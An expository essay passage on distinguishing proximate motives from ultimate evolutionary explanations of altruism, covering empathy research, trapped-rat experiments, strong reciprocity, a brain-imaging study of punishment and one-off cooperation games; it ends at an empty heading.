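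For the reverse case, suppose a mother gets up at night to feed her baby purely because she wants the baby to be comfortable. Her motive is psychologically altruistic. She loses sleep and uses energy, but the baby's survival adds to her direct fitness, so feeding it isn't evolutionary altruism.

Sober and Wilson also deny that the kind of selection behind a behaviour reveals its motive. They defend group selection, in which groups with more helpers outdo groups with fewer. In their reply to Trivers's *Review of Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's "Unto Others"*, they argue that group selection could produce helpers with egoistic motives, and that selection between individuals could produce self-serving behaviour through altruistic motives. The mother is an example of the second case if "self-serving" refers to her fitness.

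Trivers disliked the book and thought group selection was usually weak, but his view of motives was closer to the book's than the tone of the exchange suggests. He gave the example of a parent who leaps in front of a car to save a child. He found it hard to see how the parent was choosing the more pleasurable option, but he could easily imagine selection favouring the leap.

### De Waal on empathy

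De Waal wants to explain what he calls directed altruism, meaning help or comfort for an individual in pain, need or distress. He considers three ways it could arise. An animal might help on impulse when it hears a distress call or sees an injury. It might have learned to help because helping brought rewards. Or it might help deliberately, expecting either a favour in return or a benefit to the other individual.

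De Waal doubts that outside rewards are the main motivation for helping. The helper gives something up at once, whereas a favour is returned much later and care for dependent kin may never be returned, so animals have little chance to learn the connection. An animal also can't learn what helping leads to until it has helped for some other reason. De Waal compares helping with sex. As far as anyone knows, animals mate without any idea that mating leads to young, although the urge evolved because it does. He calls this separation between a motive and its evolutionary benefit "motivational autonomy".

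Empathy in his broad sense begins when one animal catches another's emotional state. Seeing the other's distress automatically activates the observer's own neural representations of similar states. At this level the observer may be trying only to end its own discomfort. When a punished rhesus infant keeps screaming, for example, other infants embrace it, mount it or pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves.

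Concern for another requires an observer to distinguish its own state from the other's. Chimpanzee bystanders sometimes put an arm round the loser of a fight, and they approach victims of serious attacks more often than victims of mild ones. The most demanding form of empathy also requires understanding what the other needs. At Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee named Krom tugged for over ten minutes at a tyre that held water but hung behind at least six others. After she gave up, Jakie, a seven-year-old she had once looked after, pushed the tyres off one by one and carried the last to her without spilling the water.

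This account helps explain how helping happens, including why it can be so quick and so closely matched to need. It also helps explain some help that is very dangerous to the helper. Chimpanzees can't swim, yet some have gone into zoo moats after drowning companions, and one adult male died trying to save an infant. It seems unlikely that he went in because he expected future favours. Empathy could also explain help with no obvious benefit to the helper or its kin, such as donations to distant tsunami victims or a bonobo's attempt to rescue an injured bird.

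The account also needs a reason why empathy became common. De Waal suggests that empathy began with parental care, because birds and mammals that noticed their offspring's needs probably left more descendants than those that didn't. Empathy could then extend to other relationships. For instance, primates often clean one another's wounds, and male macaques injured while trying to join a new group often return temporarily to their old one, where they are more likely to get this care.

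He uses kin selection and return benefits, the two ultimate explanations that empathy might seem to replace, to explain why empathy extends beyond parents and young. His evidence is that empathy is biased as both would predict. Mice respond to the pain of cagemates but not of strangers. In a brain-imaging study, seeing a cooperative partner in pain activated pain-related areas, while seeing an unfair partner in pain activated reward-related areas, at least in men.

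The evidence for this bias doesn't settle which ultimate explanation matters more. Familiar animals are often relatives as well as likely future partners, so a preference for them fits both explanations. The proximate evidence is also incomplete. Much of the evidence for the more sophisticated kinds of empathy consists of anecdotes like the one about Jakie. When two teams let chimpanzees choose between getting food only for themselves and getting it for a companion too, the chimpanzees showed no consistent concern for the companion. De Waal expected later experiments to find such concern.

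### Trapped rats and electric shocks

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues tested what makes a rat help another. They put a free rat in an arena with a rat trapped in a restrainer, whose door opened only from the outside. They ran hour-long sessions on at least 12 days. All the free rats were white Sprague-Dawley males, and some of the trapped rats were from the black-and-white Long-Evans strain. The table shows how many free rats in each group learned to open the door.

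| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with its own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lived with a Long-Evans rat | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
| Had once lived with a Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
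| Raised among Long-Evans rats from birth | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Raised among Long-Evans rats from birth | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

Two weeks with one Long-Evans rat were enough to make most Sprague-Dawley rats free trapped Long-Evans strangers. Sprague-Dawley rats that had grown up among Long-Evans rats mostly did not free strangers of their own strain. The one exception was the only one of them that had been with other Sprague-Dawley pups after its eyes opened. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others. But anxiety can't easily explain why fostered rats freed one strain and not the other, because the fostered rats tested with each strain had the same upbringing.

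Familiarity, then, seems to determine whom a rat helps. As with warmth towards childhood companions, kin selection could still explain why this tendency evolved, because, as Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out, social animals in nature typically live with relatives. Their experiment separated familiarity from relatedness, which rarely happens in the wild.

It is less clear that the free rats acted out of empathy. Both rats stayed in the arena after the door opened, so opening it also gave the free rat company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening response*, describe a continuing disagreement over whether empathy or social contact motivates the behaviour. After training rats to open the door, they found that the rats opened it sooner and more often when a cagemate was trapped behind it than when no rat was.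 The trapped rat evidently matters to the free one, but a rat seeking company would behave the same way. In a later conference abstract, de Waal says that scientists can measure animals' emotions in their faces, voices and bodies but have no access to their feelings.

With human participants, experimenters can separate motives more easily. Daniel Batson and his colleagues had people watch a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* explains that some participants believed they would have to watch Elaine receive eight more shocks if they refused, while others believed they wouldn't have to watch any more. In the second case, a person who only wants to end their own distress can do so by refusing.

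When escape was this easy, only 18% of the participants with little empathy for Elaine took her place, compared with 91% of those with strong empathy. When escape was difficult, 82% of the strongly empathic participants took her place. They were apparently not helping just to get away from an unpleasant sight.

They might still have helped to avoid guilt, which they could feel even after leaving the room. Sober and Wilson thought that egoistic explanations could still account for experiments of this kind. Batson objected in *Unto Others: A service... and a Disservice* (2000) that they had offered only explanations that experiments had already ruled out, and that he knew of no plausible one left. These explanations compete because they all answer a proximate question about the participants' motives. Even if Batson is right, that doesn't explain why people capable of empathic concern left more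 descendants than people without it, if they did.

### Return benefits without calculation

Trivers included emotions in his theory of return benefits from the beginning. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), he used his model to explain why humans have friendship, dislike, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, moralistic aggression and some aspects of guilt. He argued that these emotions regulate the exchange of help. Sympathy grows with the other person's plight, so it prompts help when help will do the most good. Gratitude prompts repayment and depends on how much the helper gave up and how much good the favour did. Moralistic anger stops people from continuing to help someone who only takes, and may frighten that person into giving something back.

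The condition for tit-for-tat shows why it could matter that sympathy responds to need. Reciprocators can resist defectors when *w*, the chance of meeting again, is greater than *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. Suppose helping costs 1. If the recipient is fairly comfortable and gains only 1.25, *w* must be above 0.8. If the recipient is desperate and gains 5, *w* need only be above 0.2. A person who feels more sympathy for the desperate will therefore tend to help where return benefits can most easily support helping, even though they know nothing about *w*, *c* or *b*.

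If sympathy and gratitude drew our ancestors into exchanges that left them with more offspring, we may have inherited those feelings without any interest in that reproductive benefit. Similarly, hunger led people to eat long before anyone knew about calories. The theory therefore does not claim that people help as an investment.

De Waal finds the same mistake in the common claim that only humans are truly altruistic because other animals care only about what they will get back. For most animals, the return comes so long after the favour that they are unlikely to connect the two.

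Some helping probably is calculated. Trivers's list of traits also includes some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy, and de Waal allows that chimpanzees may groom others deliberately to gain favours later, though grooming takes little effort. But calculation, like empathy, is a proximate mechanism. To show that an animal calculates, researchers need evidence about what it expects, and the fact that it benefited from helping doesn't show this.

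### Three sources of confusion

Researchers keep confusing proximate and ultimate explanations, even though the two complement each other. Scott-Phillips and colleagues think the danger of confusion is particularly acute in interdisciplinary research. One likely reason is that several of the fields that study human behaviour mostly look for proximate answers. A psychologist who asks why people help strangers usually wants to know about their motives, and may mistake "because it brought return benefits" for a cynical claim about those motives.

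Another reason is that important words have two meanings. "Altruism" is the obvious example, but "selfish" is nearly as ambiguous, because biologists apply it to behaviour that benefits the actor whether or not the actor seeks a benefit. De Waal accuses evolutionary biologists of hijacking the vocabulary of motivation, but his own term "return-benefits" can also mislead. He uses it for gains to the helper's kin as well as to the helper, and a reader who knows it from theories of reciprocity could easily take it to mean repayment.

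The third reason is that biologists use the language of intention as shorthand. They may write that a bird "wants" to maximise its inclusive fitness, meaning only that selection has favoured birds that behave roughly as if they wanted to. Readers who know the shorthand understand this, but those who take it literally may reject the theory because they find no such aim in the bird. Even de Waal, who carefully separates motives from evolutionary benefits, calls those benefits "ultimate goals", although in his own view the animal has no such goals.

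Researchers can cause a similar confusion by treating money as fitness. Experiments on human cooperation often pay participants according to their choices, and the payments are easy to count. Suppose a player gives away ten dollars. The gift may have no effect on the player's lifetime direct fitness, or may even win the player a useful friend, so it isn't necessarily evolutionary altruism. It isn't necessarily psychological altruism either, because the player may have wanted to look generous. The experiment measures an immediate loss of money, and establishing either kind of altruism requires further evidence.

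### How motives affect selection

Motives still matter to evolution, although Trivers comes close to denying this when he says, in a passage that de Waal quotes, that anyone who starts with motivation has "given up the evolutionary analysis at the outset". Motives affect whom an animal helps, how reliably it helps and what the help costs, so they affect the values of *r*, *b* and *c* in Hamilton's rule. Two motives may explain one feeding visit equally well and still lead to very different results over a lifetime.

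The young bird in the earlier example gives up one offspring by helping (*c* = 1), and the recipient gains three (*b* = 3). If the bird responds only to familiar calls, 70% of its help might go to full siblings and the rest to unrelated chicks. Average relatedness is then 0.35 and *rb* is 1.05, just enough for selection to favour helping. If the bird responds to any begging chick and only half of its help goes to siblings, *rb* falls to 0.75 and selection works against helping.

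Responding to need can reverse the result again. If the less selective bird saves its help for chicks that are close to starving, the same effort might give a recipient five more offspring. *rb* is then 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so selection favours helping even though half of the help goes to strangers. Being more selective isn't always better, either, because a bird that takes time to check who is begging may feed the chick too late.

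Reliability is central to Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument for psychological altruism. They compare a parent that simply wants its child to do well with a parent that wants only its own pleasure. The second looks after the child because it believes this will make it feel better, and may neglect the child if that belief fails. Selection might therefore favour some direct concern for the child, and Sober and Wilson conclude that humans probably have both altruistic and egoistic motives.

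Their argument assumes that the connection between a child's welfare and a parent's pleasure can change with experience, as ordinary beliefs can. But the connection might be fixed, in which case the pleasure-seeking parent could be about as reliable as the other. Researchers would need to know more about the proximate mechanism to decide between these two possibilities.

Motives therefore belong in an ultimate account, particularly if it tries to explain why selection favoured empathy over some other way of producing help. But this doesn't make empathy an alternative to kin selection or return benefits. If the animals that arouse empathy stopped being relatives or likely future partners, empathy could leave its bearers with fewer offspring overall. It would still explain each act of help as well as before, even while selection was making empathy rarer.

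## Does strong reciprocity explain why people cooperate or how?

Strong reciprocity is a disposition to reward cooperators and punish people who break norms, even when doing so leaves the person worse off and they expect no gain. Like empathy, it is a proximate explanation: it helps explain how people come to cooperate, but not why selection would favour such a disposition. Its advocates have often presented it alongside kin selection and reciprocal altruism, and several biologists have accused them of giving a psychological answer to an evolutionary question. This criticism applies more to some of their statements than to their research as a whole.

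### A disposition to reward and punish

The economists Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles and the anthropologist Robert Boyd were the leading figures in the group that developed the idea of strong reciprocity from about 2000. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher 2003) divides strong reciprocity into "altruistic rewarding", a predisposition to reward others for cooperative, norm-abiding behaviour, and "altruistic punishment", a propensity to impose sanctions on others for violating norms. Strong reciprocators bear the cost of rewarding or punishing even if they get no economic benefit from it. Bowles and Gintis, in a definition cited in the philosopher Jack Vromen's *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, instead call it a social preference that people act on even when they cannot *expect* to gain.

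Neither definition mentions fitness, but the difference between them matters for evolutionary explanations. A woman who punishes a cheat in anger, expecting nothing in return, may still benefit later because the cheat behaves better. She fits Bowles and Gintis's definition, but selection would respond to the benefit whether or not she foresaw it.

Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, illustrate the rewarding half of strong reciprocity with a game that two anonymous players play once. Player A chooses to cooperate or defect, and player B sees A's choice before choosing. If both cooperate they get 5 each, and if both defect they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets nothing. If A cooperates, B can get 7 by defecting or 5 by cooperating. A strong reciprocator in B's position cooperates, giving up 2 to reward A, but defects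 if A defected. In more elaborate versions of the game, 40 to 60% of the people in B's position typically gave more when A had given more. Often a similar share gave nothing, whatever A did.

Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment on the punishing half of strong reciprocity. One player had 100 units of money and could give any amount to a player who had none. An onlooker with 50 units could then pay to punish the first player, who lost three units for every unit the onlooker spent. When the first player gave away less than half, 55% of onlookers punished, and they spent more when the gift was smaller. The onlookers had lost nothing through the unfair division and could not gain money by punishing it.

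This disposition can explain a good deal about how cooperation rises and falls. In Fehr and Fischbacher's illustration, the members of a group expect one another to contribute 80% of their money to a common project. They contribute 50% on average, because some are selfish and many of the others give a little less than they expect from the rest. Next time they expect 50% and contribute about 30%, and contributions keep falling. But even a minority of strong reciprocators may make a selfish majority contribute if they can punish individual defectors.

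### The theories it was meant to improve on

The advocates thought that the standard evolutionary theories could not explain this behaviour. Kin selection might explain kindness to strangers if people could not tell strangers from relatives, but people can tell them apart and generally feel more strongly about relatives. Return-benefit reciprocity needs a later return, which a single anonymous encounter does not offer. Fehr and Fischbacher add that it works poorly in groups. When many players interact repeatedly, the only stable strategy of conditional cooperation is to cooperate if *everyone* else did so last time, so a few selfish players are enough to make cooperation break down.

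Reputation might help explain cooperation, since a person known to be generous may receive help from third parties, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. In the models that Fehr and Fischbacher review, indirect reciprocity produces helping about 40% of the time if the benefit is four times the cost, but the rate falls towards zero once individuals move between groups. Another possibility is costly signalling, in which people help to advertise their quality as mates or allies. But they could advertise it in other ways, so the theory must also explain why they do it by helping.

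These are all ultimate explanations, so a rival to them would have to be ultimate too. But the advocates of strong reciprocity were also arguing with economists, whose standard models make a proximate claim about motives, that people act from self-interest. Strong reciprocity does compete with that claim, because it holds that people sometimes pay to punish a stranger for no expected gain. Vromen describes the advocates as engaged in both debates at once. Much of the confusion probably arose because they used the same term in both.

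### The charge of confusion

West and colleagues object that advocates of strong reciprocity have "defined [it] proximately, but then given [it] as a solution to an ultimate problem". Their main example is Fehr and Fischbacher's article, which defines strong reciprocity as a predisposition and a propensity, then presents it as a powerful incentive to cooperate even when people will not meet again. West and colleagues accept that reward and punishment explain how people maintain cooperation, but argue that selection must favour cooperating, rewarding and punishing because of some direct or indirect fitness benefit.

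Robert Kurzban (2011) argues in *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* that one cannot explain why a predisposition to cooperate spread by saying that people are predisposed to reward cooperators.

That seems slightly too strong. If a population already contains many people who reward cooperators and punish cheats, someone inclined to cooperate may well leave more offspring than someone inclined to cheat. The punishers' disposition is then part of why selection favours cooperation in *others*, much as the aggression of client fish is part of why it favours honest cleaners. West and colleagues' own overview lists strong reciprocity, along with policing and sanctions, among the ways of enforcing cooperation that can make it directly benefit those who cooperate.

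Strong reciprocity cannot explain its own existence. A person who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others enjoys the same orderly group as the punishers and avoids the losses that punishing brings, so selection should favour such people over the punishers. Fehr and Henrich recognise this problem and criticise a rival theory of punishment for failing to solve it.

Separating the two questions also changes how humans seem to differ from other animals. Bowles and Gintis had asked why other animals so seldom behave like strong reciprocators. West and colleagues answer that similar behaviour is not rare at the ultimate level, since plants, insects and fish also stabilise cooperation by putting cheats at a disadvantage. They think humans are unusual mainly in the proximate means they use, such as adjusting how much they cooperate according to whether others can punish them.

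### Why do people punish?

The argument about "how" and "why" became most heated over a brain-imaging study. In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004) had 15 men play a trust game for real money with a series of anonymous partners. The man and his partner each began with 10 units. If the man sent his 10 to the partner, the experimenters quadrupled them, so the partner held 50 and could send back either half or nothing. A trustworthy partner sent back half, leaving each with 25, while an untrustworthy one kept all 50.

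Both players then received another 20 units, and the man had one minute to decide whether to give his partner up to 20 punishment points. During that minute the team measured blood flow in his brain with positron emission tomography. Each man met seven partners, but the team scanned him only in the four rounds in which the partner kept everything, each of which had different rules. One man did not trust his partners consistently, so the analysis covers the other 14.

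| Who decided that the partner would keep the money | Cost of each point to the punisher | Loss to the partner per point | Men who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 |
| The partner | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 |
| The partner | 0 | 0 (symbolic punishment) | – |
| A random device | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14 |

The men wanted to punish partners who had cheated them deliberately, but hardly blamed a partner when a random device had made the choice. The caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain that also responds to money, cocaine and nicotine, was more active when a man both wanted to hurt his partner and could do so than when he lacked either the desire or the power.

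Men with more caudate activity also spent more on punishment. This might only mean that harsher punishment is more enjoyable, so de Quervain and colleagues looked at the 11 men who imposed the same maximum penalty when punishment was free. Those with the most caudate activity in that round paid the most when punishment was costly. The researchers concluded that the activity reflected the satisfaction a man expected from punishing, and that this expectation influenced how much he was willing to pay.

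This is reasonable evidence about motives, though it comes from very few people, all of them men. Vromen mentions a well-known objection by the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, who used the study as an example of "reverse inference". Inferring satisfaction from activity in a brain region may be a mistake if the region is also active for other reasons. The link between this activity and the men's willingness to pay makes the inference more plausible but doesn't remove the problem.

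The dispute concerns two sentences near the start of the article. De Quervain and colleagues ask why people punish violators of norms although they gain nothing material by it, then hypothesize that "individuals derive satisfaction from the punishment of norm violators". In 2007 West and colleagues accepted the satisfaction as a proximate answer and pointed out that someone still had to explain why the brain evolved to find punishment satisfying. West and two co-authors were harsher in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* (2011), where, as Kurzban reports, they accused de Quervain and colleagues of asking an ultimate question and giving a proximate answer "in two adjoining sentences".

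Vromen thinks this misreads the question. People often use "why" to ask about motives. When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. The reporter may have wanted to know why Sutton didn't get an honest job instead, but he wasn't asking about natural selection. Evolutionary biologists also often phrase ultimate questions with "how", as in "How could this behaviour have evolved?"

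The rest of the article supports Vromen. De Quervain and colleagues cite existing evolutionary models of punishment, infer that selection must have produced some proximate mechanism that makes people willing to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off, and look for it. They conclude that their results illuminate "the proximate mechanism behind evolutionary models of altruistic punishment". This states the distinction plainly, so the 2011 charge against this study seems to be wrong.

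Although strong reciprocity is itself a proximate cause, looking for a mechanism behind it was still worthwhile. Vromen calls it a rather shallow proximate cause, since saying that people punish cheats because they are disposed to tells us little about their motives. They might think it their duty, want the cheat to reform, or look forward to the pleasure of revenge. De Quervain and colleagues favour the last of these and conclude that punishment isn't altruistic in the psychological sense. That conclusion goes beyond their data. A person may feel satisfied because he got something he wanted for other people's sake, such as a partner who will treat the next player fairly, and a scan of his caudate nucleus would not distinguish this satisfaction from the pleasure of revenge.

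### Altruistic compared with whom?

De Quervain and colleagues also call the punishment altruistic in the biological sense, because the punisher gives something up and the cheat becomes less likely to cheat others. West and colleagues object to this use of "altruistic" throughout the literature on strong reciprocity. Their objection does not depend on the one about confusing proximate and ultimate explanations.

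Fehr and Fischbacher define altruism as costly acts that give others economic benefits, and their experiments measure the cost in money over a session or so, not in lifetime direct fitness. Theoretical models of strong reciprocity use another definition, under which a behaviour is altruistic if the individual does worse than the other members of its group. Biologists sometimes call this "weak altruism", and it can still increase the individual's direct fitness.

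West and colleagues show this with a pair, the simplest possible group. Each individual starts with a fitness of 1. A cooperator gives up *x* to produce a benefit of 3*x*, which the pair shares equally, so each member gets 3*x*/2.

| Pair | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 + 2*x* | – |
| One cooperator, one defector | 1 + *x*/2 | 1 + 3*x*/2 |
| Two defectors | – | 1 |

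In the mixed pair, the cooperator ends up with less than its partner, which takes half the benefit and contributes nothing. But the cooperator still gains *x*/2 by cooperating, because it would have had only 1 if it had defected. It also gains *x*/2 by cooperating if its partner cooperates, because it gets 1 + 2*x* instead of the 1 + 3*x*/2 it would have got by defecting.

Cooperators spread even though they get less than the defector in every mixed pair, because selection depends on average payoffs across the population, and theirs is higher. Suppose that *x* is 1, that half the population cooperates, and that individuals pair up at random. Half of the cooperators are paired with each other and get 3, and the other half get 1.5, for an average of 2.25. Half of the defectors are paired with cooperators and get 2.5, and the other half are paired with each other and get 1, for an average of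 1.75. In Hamilton's scheme the cooperators' behaviour is mutual benefit.

The result depends on the size of the benefit. If the benefit were only 1.5*x*, each member of the pair would get 0.75*x* and a cooperator would lose 0.25*x* whatever its partner did. Public projects in large groups are usually like this, because each contributor gets back only a small part of what they put in. Cooperation in such a group gives the contributor a direct net benefit only if they also gain in some other way, and models of strong reciprocity often include competition between groups as a source of that gain.

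### Groups that survive and groups that don't

Gintis published the best-known of these models in 2000. It contains self-interested agents, who neither cooperate nor punish, and strong reciprocators, who cooperate and punish those who don't. Occasionally a war, famine or other disaster threatens to wipe out a group. Members of a group that may soon perish have little reason to expect to meet again, so return-benefit reciprocity is of little use then, but strong reciprocators keep cooperating.

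As Fehr and Henrich summarise the model, strong reciprocators do worse than selfish people within each group, but groups with many strong reciprocators survive more often. The two effects can balance, so both types persist. This would fit the experiments, in which some people reciprocate and others are consistently selfish.

Gintis uses the model to attempt an ultimate explanation of strong reciprocity, and does not treat the disposition as the reason for its own success. West and colleagues object that he calls strong reciprocators altruistic and says self-interest can't justify what they do, although a strong reciprocator that helps its group survive may survive with it. Comparing a strong reciprocator only with its neighbours leaves out a benefit they share, as it does for the cooperator in the mixed pair.

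They support this with a second calculation. In a group of four, each member starts with one unit of resources. One member contributes its unit, which the group doubles and divides equally. The contributor now has 0.5 units and the others have 1.5 each, so their shares of the group's resources are 0.1 and 0.3. In a second group, all four members are defectors who contribute nothing, so each has a share of 0.25. This group is poorer, and the calculation assumes that it reproduces only 0.3 times as much as the first. Each defector in it then has a fitness of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, compared with 0.1 for the contributor. The contributor is therefore much less fit than the other members of its own group but fitter than the defectors in the second group.

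For a group of *N* that multiplies contributions by *m*, a single cooperator does better than a defector in the poorer group if

*P* < *m*/(*m* + *N* − 1),

where *P* is the success of the poorer group as a fraction of the richer group's. In the example the limit is 2/5, or 0.4. In a group of 100 it would be 2/101, so the poorer group would have to be almost wiped out.

The calculation also assumes that every group of defectors does badly. If such groups mostly competed with one another, about half of them would win. A defector's average fitness would then be halfway between 0.25 and 0.075, or about 0.16, and the lone contributor would do worse. West and colleagues have therefore shown that cooperation in these models *can* bring a direct benefit, but not that it usually does. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the simulations how much direct and indirect benefits each contribute.

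Indirect benefits could matter even if no group contains close family. If the disposition is genetic and strong reciprocators are far more common in some groups than in others, a strong reciprocator's neighbours are more likely than average to carry the same genes for it, so helping the group helps those genes. West and colleagues point out that models of this kind of selection between groups are mathematically equivalent to models of kin selection in the broad sense, so the benefits of group competition can still be divided into direct and indirect fitness benefits.

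Another model, published by Boyd, Gintis and two colleagues in 2003, addresses the problem of people who cooperate but leave punishing to others. Groups compete in pairs, and individuals acquire their behaviour by imitation. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff in every round, however many others cooperate, whereas punishing lowers it only when there is somebody to punish. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers are therefore hardly worse off than people who cooperate without punishing, and even weak competition between groups can keep punishers common.

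Fehr and Fischbacher simulated this model with 64 groups of various sizes. Without punishment, cooperation collapsed in groups of 16 or more. When individuals could punish defectors, groups of 32 sustained 40% cooperation. When they could also punish those who failed to punish, groups of several hundred reached 70 to 80%. The process could therefore work under the assumed conditions. Whether human groups met those conditions is a historical question, and Fehr and Fischbacher describe the evidence on competition between groups as suggestive but not conclusive.

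### Did the advocates confuse the two questions?

Vromen's defence centres on models like these. He agrees with West and colleagues that strong reciprocity is a proximate cause of cooperation and that it would be a mistake to offer it as an ultimate explanation, but he denies that its advocates do so. He says they try to explain the disposition itself, in two separate ways. They use brain scans and similar studies to look for the motives behind it, and they use evolutionary models, mostly ones in which culture and genes influence each other's evolution, to look for why it spread.

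Bowles and Gintis's standard for an evolutionary model is also quite conventional. The model should show that selection can maintain strong reciprocators once they are common, and that a small number of them can spread in a population that initially has none. Biologists apply the same standard to tit-for-tat, which easily persists once it is common but has difficulty spreading from small numbers.

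Fehr and Henrich's paper is the best evidence for Vromen's reading. They put their experiments under the heading of proximate patterns, stress that the paper deals with the *ultimate* sources of strong reciprocity, and conclude that researchers need new evolutionary approaches to explain it. In a later paper from the same group, *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality*, Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008) also keep the proximate and ultimate questions apart. They say that people take pleasure in acting ethically, a claim about motives, and argue separately that ethical behaviour enhanced fitness in the past. If it enhanced the fitness of the people who behaved ethically, West and colleagues could reasonably ask why anyone would call it altruism in the evolutionary sense.

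Vromen admits that the advocates were not always careful. They came from different disciplines, disagreed with one another, and sometimes wrote as if an experiment could reveal motives and evolutionary origins at once. Most importantly, he admits that they show what is new about strong reciprocity by contrasting it with the behaviour of "reciprocal altruists", whom they portray as people who help only because they expect to profit later. Fehr and Henrich, for example, say that a reciprocal altruist accepts a loss to help only when expecting "to recoup some long-term net benefits".

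Vromen calls this completely mistaken, since Trivers's theory is an ultimate one and does not require any such calculation. The mistake is especially strange because Bowles and Gintis say that ultimate explanations do not specify motives, and because advocates of strong reciprocity have suggested that moralistic aggression, one of the motives Trivers proposed, might also motivate strong reciprocators. Someone who punishes a cheat purely out of indignation could be a strong reciprocator even if that indignation evolved because it brought his ancestors return benefits.

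This error treats an ultimate explanation as a motive, which is the reverse of the error that West and colleagues allege. But it helps explain their allegation. A biologist who knows that reciprocal altruism is an ultimate explanation, and who reads that strong reciprocity succeeds where reciprocal altruism fails, will naturally suppose that strong reciprocity is also meant to be an ultimate explanation.

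Some passages do fit the original charge. Fehr and Fischbacher open their article by asking why humans are so unusual among animals in cooperating with large numbers of non-relatives, and propose that "unique patterns of human altruism provide the answer". If the question is evolutionary, as the comparison with other species suggests, this amounts to saying that people evolved to cooperate because they are cooperative. Apart from this lapse, Fehr and Fischbacher observe the distinction. They discuss proximate theories and evolutionary origins under separate headings, and correctly call reciprocal altruism an ultimate explanation.

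*Beyond revenge* (2011), a later study of punishment and the brain, comes closer to the pattern that West and colleagues describe. It states that theories based on kinship and repeated interaction cannot explain why people help strangers anonymously, and presents strong reciprocity as the theory that can. Its only evolutionary explanation is a remark that altruistic punishment may have developed through the coevolution of genes and culture. A reader could easily conclude that punishment itself explains the cooperation that kin selection cannot.

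On the whole, Vromen is right about the research programme, and West and colleagues are right about some of the language its members used to present it. This does not show that any of the evolutionary models is correct. Price (2008) reviewed work on strong reciprocity and found useful data but no convincing case that human cooperation required group selection. Vromen notes doubts about whether uncoordinated punishment could have evolved among people without a central authority. These criticisms concern why strong reciprocity evolved, so they challenge the advocates' models directly, which a brain scan or a definition cannot do.

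## Can one-off games reveal why human cooperation evolved?

In a one-off game, experimenters tell players that they will not play the same partner again. Such games can provide evidence about people's motives by showing that they help or punish strangers without expecting anything in return. On their own, the games can't show why selection favoured those motives, because a disposition that loses money in a laboratory may have benefited people in the settings where it evolved. Researchers can learn more about evolution from the games by working out how different evolutionary histories would lead people to play and checking which prediction fits.

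### Paying to punish a stranger

Much of the argument goes back to an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. In each round, four players each received 20 units of money and decided how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the money in the pool and shared it equally among the four. Price explains that in public-goods games like this one, the multiplier is greater than one but smaller than the number of players. The group therefore earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player gets back less than one unit for every unit they contribute, so someone who only wanted money would contribute nothing.

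In some rounds the players could also punish. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook illustration of the experiment, a player could give up one unit to take three away from a low contributor. Sigmund (2007) describes six rounds without punishment followed by six with it. The groups changed after every round, and the players knew they would never meet the same person twice.

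Contributions fell over the rounds when players could not punish each other and rose when they could. 84% of the players punished somebody at least once. Sigmund reports that contributions quickly reached almost 100%, but his description also covers an earlier experiment by the same economists in which some groups stayed together.

Even a selfish player might contribute to avoid being punished, so the puzzle is why anyone paid to punish. Punishment may turn a cheat into a cooperator, but that benefits only the cheat's future partners, who will never include the punisher. Elster (2005) adds that in several experiments of this kind, players have good reason to believe that even the experimenter can't identify their choices. These players can hardly be punishing to impress the experimenter.

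Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards defectors are the proximate mechanism behind the punishment. They also argued that kin selection, reciprocal altruism and signalling can't explain why people cooperate with strangers in one-off interactions. The second conclusion is about evolution, and it requires an assumption that the experiment did not test.

### From the laboratory to the past

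The argument is roughly that return benefits don't explain why people evolved dispositions to help and punish, because people do both even when they can't get anything back. On this view, if the dispositions had evolved through return benefits, people would help and punish only when a return was possible.

The middle step assumes that evolved mechanisms track fitness in every setting, including a laboratory, but few do. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive*, give the example of men who are attracted to women on birth control. The attraction can't lead to children while the contraception works, but nobody concludes that sexual attraction evolved for something other than reproduction. Men respond to cues such as age and health, which used to predict fertility and which contraception doesn't change.

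Selection responds to a disposition's average effect on fitness across all the situations in which it operates. Suppose punishing a cheat always reduces the punisher's fitness by 1, but half the time the two meet again and the cheat's better behaviour raises the punisher's fitness by 3. Punishing then brings an average gain of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so selection favours it. An experimenter who studies only one-off encounters will record a loss of 1 every time, measured in money rather than fitness.

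This removes a reason for ruling out the idea that punishment evolved through return benefits, but it doesn't show that it did. Kin selection, reputation and competition between groups also remain possible explanations.

### A mismatch with the past

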